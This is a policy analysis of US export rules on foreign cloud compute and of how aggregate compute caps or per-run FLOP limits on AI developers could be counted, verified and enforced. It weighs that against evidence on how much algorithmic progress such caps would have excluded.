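A looser group of companies is harder to identify. Suppliers must find out whether a data centre's customers are under direct or indirect "ownership or control" from a restricted country, and there is no minimum ownership percentage. National Law Review reports that BIS added this test to stop companies avoiding the rules through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight reads the test as extending the idea of an ultimate parent to companies that control others without owning them. A company with 40% of a venture might control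 it if the other owners held small stakes or had agreed to let it choose the directors.

BIS used a stricter arithmetic test in its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which covers the Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods) and a few similar lists. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed organisations, even if the company itself is not on a list. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes are added together, so two listed organisations with 30% and 20% are enough. Control without ownership does not trigger the rule.

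The 50% test also applies down a chain of companies. If a listed organisation owns half of one foreign company, which owns half of another, both companies are subject to the restrictions. Counting by ownership share would attribute only a quarter of the second company's chips to the listed organisation.

A government would need to change the test before using it in an aggregate limit. BIS only needs to decide whether a restriction applies, but a regulator enforcing a cap also has to decide how many chips to count toward each owner's total. If two developers each own half of a venture with 20,000 chips, both meet the 50% test. Counting all 20,000 toward each developer's total would double-count them, and counting 10,000 toward each would be wrong if one developer used them all.

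BIS (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026 and has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) linked the extension to a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports.

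### Adding up sites and customers

The 12 million TPP threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers", which are sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If a Chinese company rents 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the 900 chips total about 14 million TPP, and the supplier needs a licence. If the sites were not linked, each would be counted separately, at under 5 million TPP.

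The rule therefore does not limit how much compute one company can rent in total. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any operator crossing the threshold. At 40% utilisation, those 7,000 chips could do about 8,800 training runs of 10^22 FLOP each in a year. BIS could still intervene by telling particular suppliers that they need a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule's import allowance for small recipients was stricter in this respect, because BIS added up the shipments each recipient received from all exporters.

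It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the compute used by unrelated customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at the same site, their combined use is above the threshold, but each company's own use is well below it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) found no clear answer in the rule and advised operators to find a way to measure use across all their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) instead recommended tracking the compute used by each group of related customers.

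Adding up the compute used by unrelated customers makes sense if the aim is to keep large amounts of computing power from a group of countries. To cap each developer, the regulator would need to add up what that developer used at every provider, whether or not those providers are linked, and count unrelated developers separately. A cloud company could not make that calculation alone, because it would not know what its customers rented elsewhere.

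### Work done for someone else

A company can also benefit from chips it has no contract to use. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS included cases where a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or provides models to it. Suppose a Japanese company plans to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese retailer. A supplier that knew of the plan would need a licence to send the chips, even if the retailer would never have access to them.

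This is very broad because it includes companies that merely provide models. If the Japanese company trained a model for its home market and later sold a copy to one Chinese customer, all 1,000 chips might count as compute provided for that customer. A general cap with the same wording would count a popular model's chips toward the totals of thousands of its users. A more sensible rule would count ordinary serving toward the total of the developer that runs the model, and count toward a client's total only the work that client commissioned.

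Experiments are especially hard to attribute. BIS's examples all involve models, so they clearly cover a contractor that delivers a finished model to a Chinese company. It is less clear whether they cover a contractor that trains thousands of small models, discards them and sends its client a report on which methods worked. That report could contribute more to algorithmic progress than a model would.

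Independent developers could also divide their research between them. Suppose two companies each have a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents and agree to share the results of their experiments. Neither owns the other, and each uses only its own chips, but both learn from experiments run on 100,000. They gain most if they would otherwise have done the same experiments. To remove this advantage, a regulator could count the chips used in joint projects in full against both companies' caps.

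### Changes of use and exempt uses

A chip can shift from one company's total to another's without being physically moved. Under the November rule, a data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips. Whichever company has the chips at the time must get the licence, even if it played no part in importing them.

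BIS also made it harder for suppliers to plead ignorance. They must obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. An equivalent rule in a domestic cap would count a chip's compute against its owner's limit until the owner showed who was using it. Cloud companies would then have a strong reason to identify their customers.

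Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and points out that data centres must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold.

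The rule exempts compute that restricted companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts each user sees on an online shop or social network. Suppliers need no licence for this compute if they report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or other new content do not qualify. Katten notes a conflict within the rule, because its introduction suggests that data centres serving recommender systems will also need a licence after 90 days.

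The exemption could matter a lot in Johor if DayOne's main customer is ByteDance, whose video app relies on recommendations. The same chips can rank videos and later train a language model. An aggregate limit that covered research but exempted serving would have the same weakness, and the regulator would have to know who was using each chip and for what.

### How much compute the rule might remove

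The rule does not appear to cover chips in the United States. According to National Law Review, the licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and a chip that stays in an American data centre has not been exported. A Chinese company renting chips in Virginia would therefore not be covered, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. Data centres that American companies run abroad are covered.

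ChinaTalk estimated how long the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute. In its model, each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. If that held over the whole range, stopping half of the rented compute would cause a delay of just over five months.

The model's largest uncertainty is how much the rule will actually stop, which accounts for about half the spread in its results. ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all the visible rented compute suitable for advanced training. But BIS may approve many licences or interpret the recommender exemption generously, and Chinese companies may obtain chips through intermediaries that hide the real user. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly.

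The estimates cover compute, and ChinaTalk expects a shorter delay in Chinese models' abilities because developers can learn from American models or steal them. The model behind the estimates also leaves out clusters of 2,000 chips or fewer, since advanced training needs larger ones. A cluster of 2,000 H100s could do about 2,500 runs of 10^22 FLOP each in a year. The estimated delay therefore applies mainly to large training runs, and the effect on research through small experiments could be quite different.

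## What must be observed to enforce each limit

To enforce a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents on the example developer, an inspector has to know how many chips it uses. Enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run requires the same count, because checking the known chips proves little if the developer might have others. The inspector also has to know which chips were training a model and which were serving one, which jobs contributed to the same model, and how many operations each job took.

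*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem similarly. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work took place as described, that known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has undeclared data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A per-run limit depends on all three checks, whereas an aggregate limit on chips depends mainly on the third, along with rental records that show whose limit each chip counts towards.

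Governments have little independent evidence on any of this. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order both relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

### Shavit's scheme of 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for checking training runs, both within a country and between rival countries, and much of the later work builds on it. When a model trains on many chips, each chip holds some of the model's parameters in its memory. Under the scheme, the chip's built-in software would copy those parameters at random moments and record a hash of them, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The developer would keep a transcript of every run, including the training data, the settings and periodic copies of the parameters.

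Inspectors would pick chips at random from an international directory of owners, read the recorded codes and ask for the transcript behind each one. They would then repeat a few short stretches of training and check that the results roughly matched. A transcript that passed would show how large the run was. Shavit would also require every run to start from random parameters that inspectors could regenerate, so they could tell a new run from the continuation of an old one.

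Random checks work for large runs because they leave traces on many chips. Shavit assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

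A lower limit requires more checks. By Shavit's formula, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors. At 10^22 FLOP, a month-long run would fit on one or two of the chips he assumes, and inspectors would have to check every chip in the world nearly twice a month.

Even a high limit on single training runs would require records of small experiments. An inspector who finds a piece of a model on a chip can't tell from it whether the run was huge or a five-minute trial. Shavit's scheme therefore needs a transcript for every run that used the sampled chips, and he left it to future work to find a simpler way to prove that a run was short.

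He presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve. Nobody had a reliable test for a false transcript, and small variations in the hardware mean that repeating a training run never gives exactly the same result. Many chips already in use lacked the security features the scheme needs. Three years later, Ansari still placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 hardware methods.

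### Counting and locating chips

Counting new chips is easier because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that only three companies produce the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and delivery to a registered data centre.

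For chips already in use, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries declare their data centres and keep a registry of the chips in them. Inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample and install cameras to make sure the chips stayed where they were. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

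A chip could also report its own location. Servers at known places send it a message and time the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. The difficult part is protecting the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity, since another device with the same key could reply in its place.

Location checks are starting to appear in commerce. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported in late 2026 that Nvidia would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location checks mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*,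 but it has not become law.

Records of past sales leave large gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted worldwide to the companies that own them. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller known companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips.

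Satellites can help find large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think outside observers can find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly from their cooling equipment. That figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. Three of the treaty proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare would begin monitoring or licensing at 16, about 100 and about 1,000 H100-equivalents, so enforcers would need chip records to find most of the sites covered.

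Counting errors matter more under a per-run limit than under a cap on total compute. If inspectors overlook 1,000 of the example developer's chips, their count is off by 2% of a 50,000-chip cap. Under a per-run limit of 10^24 FLOP, those 1,000 chips could complete a prohibited run in 29 days.

### Telling what the chips are doing

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between the chips. A regulator could add up a customer's total by combining records from several companies, but these records leave out chips that developers own. Ansari also reports that software has identified AI training from such data and power use with 95% accuracy, though the tests took place in cooperative settings.

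Power use can provide evidence of training without any access to the chips. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. At that rate, testing each five-minute period separately would produce about three false alarms a day, so an inspector would want to combine readings over a longer period.

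These results come from simulated data centres. Work on real hardware has so far focused on single chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from a real H200 chip.

The simulations also assumed that one main job dominated each site. Small training jobs took up a tenth of the power, and the method had to decide whether the main job was training or serving. A laboratory running a thousand small experiments at once would look quite different. Even a correct detection shows only that training is taking place. It doesn't give the run's total FLOP or connect the run to earlier stages of the same model.

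To fill that gap, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of all its jobs, inspectors confirm as many as they can, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 8% of the example developer's yearly computation, so the developer would have to account for at least 92%. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require it to account for more than 99.9%, including nearly all its small experiments.

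Inspectors could avoid much of this work by restricting the network. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry users' text but not the volume of data that chips exchange in a shared training run. Inspectors would check cables and network equipment instead of code. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would need more than seven months for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but they could finish an experiment of 10^22 FLOP in just over two days. The restriction would hinder some permitted uses, such as serving models that produce video, and could become outdated as training methods change.

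An aggregate limit set as a computation budget also requires evidence of activity, but much less of it. A meter on each chip could count operations without recording their purpose. H100s already have internal counters, but NVIDIA built them for finding faults, and they would be easy to tamper with. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype.

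The estimates of readiness favour chip counts. Scher and Thiergart's date from November 2024.

| Method | What it shows | Estimated readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and on-site counts | Number of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Location from response times | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tamper-evident seals and enclosures | Whether anyone has altered a chip | 1–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
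| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours per customer at one provider | Usable now | Ansari |
| Meter on the chip | Operations performed | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread widely | Ansari |
| Power meter at the data centre | Whether the main job is training | Tested in simulation | Kimpson and colleagues |

### What inspectors would learn

A chip count reveals a company's capacity, which competitors can often estimate anyway, but checks on its work could expose its models, training data and code. Shavit proposes doing these checks in a small data centre that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer would first hand over only hashes of its transcripts, and the inspectors would learn only whether the transcripts were genuine and the runs complied. Scher and Thiergart consider such a facility hard to build, because both sides would have to be sure that nothing could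 leak. They liken the sensitivity of a government's AI code, in some futures, to that of its nuclear weapons' locations.

The confidentiality problem is worse for small experiments. A full record of them would show which ideas a company had tried and which had worked, often before it used any of them in a product. A leak would spread the methods that the limit was meant to hold back.

Baker and colleagues limit the intrusion by considering only uses of thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s working for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so their approach suits a high per-run limit better than one of 10^24 FLOP. They regard staff interviews and whistleblower protection as the methods closest to being ready, but can't say how well these would work. An employee might well notice a huge secret training run, but would have little reason to mention one more small experiment.

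Counting chips avoids exposing most of these secrets because it doesn't reveal how the chips are used, and enforcing a cap without exemptions doesn't require that information. Checks on declared work can't replace a chip count, however. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips, but it expressly excludes undeclared chips. Where no check gives enough assurance, inspectors can instead confirm that chips are switched off, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require.

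### How better algorithms add to the work

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. He assumes a per-run limit, with all but the smallest groups of chips in monitored data centres. As algorithms improved, governments would have to keep lowering that limit, and eventually developers could train dangerous models on groups of chips too small to monitor.

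How soon this happens depends on the rate of progress. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today and governments don't monitor groups of up to 16 H100s, which can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the model will fit within that amount in a little under six years. Barnett cites estimates of up to 60 times a year, at which it would take 18 months. At the 1.6 to 1.7 times that METR cites, it would take about 12 or 13 years. His argument holds at any of these rates, but it is much less urgent at the slower ones.

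An aggregate limit would also have to fall. In Shavit's scheme, cutting the per-run limit to a third triples the number of chips to check, whereas lowering a cap on chips doesn't make a large company's chips harder to count. A lower cap would eventually cover many small owners, though. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Most of these probably contain few AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that.

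All the estimates of progress come from years when developers were rapidly adding compute, so they may overstate how fast methods would improve under a tight limit on total compute. They are a better guide to progress under a per-run limit, which would not restrict small experiments.

Barnett thinks that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to limit both compute and research into better methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check restrictions on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but says that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. How easily inspectors could check depends partly on how much computing equipment experiments require, and many useful experiments need very little.

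Barnett also warns that governments will get no clear sign that they have waited too long. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will first be able to speed up AI research dangerously, so he concludes that governments should act early. Taken alone, that reasoning would justify acting at almost any time, because the warning sign is always missing. It is more persuasive for the inexpensive steps he recommends, such as tracking chips and funding research on monitoring tools, which he says have not advanced beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Governments could still develop those tools later, but chips would be much harder to trace once they had spread among thousands of owners. A chip registry would also be useful under either limit.

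## How many past advances would have fit under a cap

In his 2025 study of compute requirements, Barnett tested compute limits by considering which past discoveries they would have ruled out. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the combined speed of the researchers' hardware.

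These projects used little compute by commercial standards. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including trial versions. Eight H100s could do that in about three and a half hours. The largest project, which trained models to predict several tokens at once, used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP. All 36 projects together used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which the example developer's fleet could do in ten hours.

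Barnett then counted how many projects would have fit under caps of various sizes. About half would have fit under a budget equal to GPT-2's training compute, on the order of 10^21 FLOP, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress". He also expected US export controls to have little effect on this progress in rival countries, which probably already have enough chips for such research.

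Losing half of all advances would still matter. If each contributed equally to the threefold yearly improvement that Barnett cites, the rate would fall to the square root of three, or about 1.7 times a year. A tenfold improvement would then take more than four years instead of about two. A better argument for his conclusion is that these caps are so tight. One H100 performs 10^21 FLOP in about a month, far less than any of the proposed rules would leave a large developer. All 36 projects would have fit within a budget of 10^24 FLOP.

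Advances are taking more computation to develop, so a fixed cap would exclude more of them over time. Excluding projects with negligible FLOP, the computation used to develop an advance grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Eight of the 11 advances from before 2021 would have fit within 10^21 FLOP, but none of the eight from 2024 would have. If these trends continue to 2028, the median project will use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and the median computation among projects with non-negligible FLOP will be 10^24 FLOP. A project budget of 10^24 FLOP would then exclude about half of those projects.

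The growth doesn't prove that new ideas need more compute. Chip performance per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.3 each year, so researchers were also spending more money. Those with more hardware tended to run more computation, and some may have used a thousand chips simply because they had them.

### One paper, one run, one company

Barnett's FLOP figures cover all the runs behind a paper, so a cap on them limits one project's total compute. A per-run limit set at the same number would exclude fewer projects. The difference depends on the largest run's share of each project's total, which Barnett does not list. The table applies several caps to his figures under two assumptions about that share.

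| Cap | Projects allowed, as a budget | As a per-run limit, if the largest run was half the total | As a per-run limit, if it was a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 of 36 | 15 | 18 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 25 | 29 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 35 | 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 36 | 36 |

A total-compute budget of 10^23 FLOP would have excluded seven projects, but a per-run limit of the same size would have excluded at most one. At 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaties by Miotti and by Yudkowsky and Soares, neither kind of cap would have excluded any project.

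A real aggregate limit would be tighter than the budget column suggests. Barnett's count gives every project the whole allowance, but a company has to share one allowance among all its projects. Five of the entries are DeepSeek projects from 2024, with totals between 2.8 × 10^21 and 1.74 × 10^23 FLOP. A yearly budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP would have covered any one of them, but together they took 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so DeepSeek would have had to drop some or spread the work over nearly three years. A per-run limit of 2 × 10^23 FLOP would have allowed all five in the same year.

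### Methods that need chips but little computation

Nine of the 36 projects used negligible FLOP. Most of these reorganise a calculation without changing its result, for example by dividing it among many chips. Researchers can test such a method without training a whole model, because the finished model would be the same. They run a few steps, check that the numbers match and measure the time.

However, testing a way of coordinating hundreds of chips requires hundreds of chips. ZeRO, the memory-saving technique described earlier, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, and PTD-P, which combines several ways of dividing a model, used about 480. Running 480 H100s for one minute at 40% utilisation uses only about 10^19 FLOP, so hardly any FLOP limit would stop this research, whether it applied to single runs or to total compute.

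A tight hardware cap could hold back some advances, but mainly those that help developers get around the cap. Barnett found hardware figures for 23 of the projects, and nine of those used more than eight H100s' worth. Eight of the nine only reorganise the arithmetic. Such methods raise utilisation or save memory, but most do not reduce the number of operations a model needs. They would therefore add little capability under a per-run FLOP limit, but they are more valuable under a hardware cap.

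Counting these methods also makes a small FLOP budget look more permissive than it is. Barnett marks 13 of the 36 methods as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced. The other 23 change the model, its data, its numerical precision or the way it learns, and only seven of those would have fit within 10^21 FLOP, compared with half of the full list.

The result for eight H100s is less certain because 13 projects have no hardware figure, and they include most of the expensive ones. Ten took more than 10^22 FLOP, and six took more than 10^23, which would take eight H100s over a year. Researchers could wait that long, but many would probably choose a different project. The result is clearer at higher caps. All 23 projects with known hardware would have fit within 500 H100s, a hundredth of the 50,000-chip cap applied to the example developer.

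### What the published totals leave out

Barnett presented the study as "initial work" at a 2025 workshop. His totals come from published experiments, so they leave out most of the failures. If every project really took 100 times the published compute, a budget of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed 11 of the 36 instead of 18, and nine of those 11 would be the projects with negligible FLOP. A budget of 10^24 would have allowed 24 instead of all 36. The results for a per-run limit would hardly change, because failed experiments add to a company's total without making any single run larger.

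Testing a method at scale can require larger runs than discovering it. Such tests often appear in later papers, which Barnett's figure for the original advance does not include. His list contains two compute-intensive methods that DeepSeek took up after others had published them. One is fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to supply missing text inside a document. The original work took 6.55 × 10^22 FLOP and DeepSeek's test took 8.64 × 10^22. The other is multi-token prediction, for which the original researchers used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP and DeepSeek used 1.74 × 10^23. In both cases, the later work used within a factor of about two of the original compute. For a method that began with 10^19 FLOP, a convincing test near the frontier could take thousands of times as much compute as the discovery.

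Barnett could not include methods that closed laboratories keep secret. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI, one such laboratory, spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute outside the final runs of its released models. At $2 per H100-hour and 20% utilisation, that would buy about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly a thousand times the total for all 36 projects. Much of it may have gone to unreleased models and synthetic data instead of new methods. But a company with this much research compute might lose a great deal under an aggregate cap that would easily have accommodated every published project.

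The study also leaves out post-training, an omission that matters more since 2025. Barnett noted that post-training generally used much less compute at the time, so experiments on it might also need less. He warned that this could change as developers spent more on reinforcement learning, and they have since done so. His catalogue contains none of the techniques for training models to reason, which Epoch AI credits with a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute.

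All these omissions mean that researchers used more compute than Barnett counted, but they may have needed less. With a fixed allowance, they could have tested ideas on smaller models, stopped unpromising runs early and skipped comparisons that merely strengthen a paper. Modest reductions would not change the count much. If every project could have used half its published compute, a budget of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed 21 of them instead of 18.

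Scarcity could also change which methods researchers look for. Barnett thinks strong caps might lead them to look for methods that take little compute to develop and work best in models trained with little compute. These methods would be especially useful to a developer training just below a per-run limit.

### Large advances and small ones

Barnett's count gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor change in how a program splits text into tokens. A cap that allowed most of the methods on the list could still slow progress greatly if the few it excluded were the most important. The researchers mentioned earlier who trained small language models at two sizes tried to estimate how large each advance was. Josephson (2025), who co-wrote that study, explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that they called an advance compute-independent if it already helps at small sizes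 and compute-dependent if it helps mainly with large amounts of compute.

The group used earlier papers to estimate a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. It classed both as compute-dependent. It estimated gains of about 1.7 each for two methods it classed as compute-independent: layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode the positions of words.

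In their own experiments, they trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. For each method, they measured how many steps a model using it needed to match the error of a model without it. The table shows the resulting compute-equivalent gains, where a value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
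|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

These results are too limited to settle the question. The group tested only two model sizes, about twofold apart, and did not test the Transformer or mixture-of-experts models, which had the largest estimated gains. The combined gain of the "independent" methods fell by almost half at the larger size, so it may not carry over to a frontier model. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. At 110 million parameters, both "dependent" methods reached a lower error than the baseline in the same number of steps, which by the group's definition should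 give a gain of at least 1.

Multi-query attention is also a poor test of their idea. Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each token to earlier ones, and the multi-query version saves memory by sharing some intermediate results. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that this made longer inputs practical, but that the method performed worse than ordinary attention on inputs of the same length. Training error on inputs of a fixed length does not measure that benefit.

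Josephson nevertheless concluded that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate". Barnett's figure for the Transformer contradicts the claim about development, because its inventors needed only 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all the experiments they published. An advance can become more valuable at large scale and still be detectable in small experiments.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the work on software intelligence explosions, raised the related objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs are truly at the frontier. Josephson replied that leading laboratories now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. At 40% utilisation, 100 H100s running for a week perform about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If researchers need experiments of that size, a per-run limit of 10^24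 FLOP would allow about 40 times the compute each one uses.

Josephson expects export controls to slow progress by making the largest advances harder to discover and test, while smaller improvements continue. Barnett's more sceptical view rests on counting advances without weighing their effects, and Josephson's rests on gains estimated mostly from other papers. Later experiments support one of Josephson's points and weaken another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but that most of the individual changes they tested gained less than a factor of two and had a smaller combined effect than their separate gains implied. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates the total gain from five such changes, including rotary embeddings and a newer form of normalisation, at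 less than a factor of 1.5. That is well below the factor of 3.48 in the earlier experiments, though the two groups used different baselines.

Poor results in small models may also come from poor tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that this sensitivity fades as models grow. The regular scaling pattern appears in models with as few as about 4 million parameters, but only after a far more extensive search for good settings than most researchers carry out. Such a search reproduced the field's conclusion about where to place normalisation layers in a Transformer, which had taken years to reach. The paper also reports statistical limits on how far one can extrapolate from small models.

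## Improvements that pay off mainly at large scale

A method can be discovered with little compute and still do little good until someone uses it in a large training run. The best evidence for per-run limits comes from these scale-dependent improvements. Their compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the run, usually increasing as runs get larger, as it does for the advances Josephson's group called compute-dependent. Such a method might cut the compute a model needs by half at 10^18 FLOP and by nine-tenths at 10^24. A per-run limit may not stop researchers from discovering a scale-dependent method, but it limits how much they gain from it.

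### The Transformer and its predecessor

Gundlach and colleagues measured this for the Transformer by comparing it with its main predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. They trained both designs on the same web text at eight sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 11 million for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. They tuned both with equal effort, fitted scaling laws to the best results, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same error.

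The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern Transformer at about 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as much at about 10^17 FLOP, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought's analysis of the study. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer without four later refinements, such as rotary embeddings. The modern Transformer was only about 1.3 times as efficient as the retro one, and that advantage barely changed as the models grew.

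Gundlach and colleagues found one other large scale-dependent gain, in the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. A rule from 2020 put most additional compute into a bigger model, while the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases both equally. They calculated the difference from a published formula instead of training models. The two rules are about equally efficient near 10^20 FLOP, but Chinchilla is roughly ten times as efficient near 10^23.

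Gundlach and colleagues multiplied all the gains together and estimated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, as the training compute of notable models grew to about 10^23 FLOP. The Transformer contributed a factor of 846, Chinchilla about 10, and everything else about 2.5. Forethought reports that the total falls to 155-fold if every run is held at 10^18 FLOP, or about 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. Elsewhere in their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate only a 20-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP over about a decade, so the 155-fold figure is uncertain.

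The larger total depends on a long extrapolation, because the team trained no LSTM with more than about 10^17 FLOP but estimated its disadvantage at 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI reads the results as a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, close to Forethought's 28-fold at 10^17. But if the gain keeps growing at the rate each reading implies, by 10^23 FLOP it reaches about 14,000-fold for Epoch and 2,500-fold for Forethought. The LSTM might also do better with more tuning, since few researchers have studied how to scale it up. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence of how large it becomes.

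### How far a limit would have to fall

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit each training run to 10^24 FLOP and restrict research. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so a limit alone would soon permit dangerous models. Forethought argues that if much of this fall came from training runs getting larger, a hard cap would stop that part of it. The cap would then work better than older estimates implied, and governments would have less need to police research.

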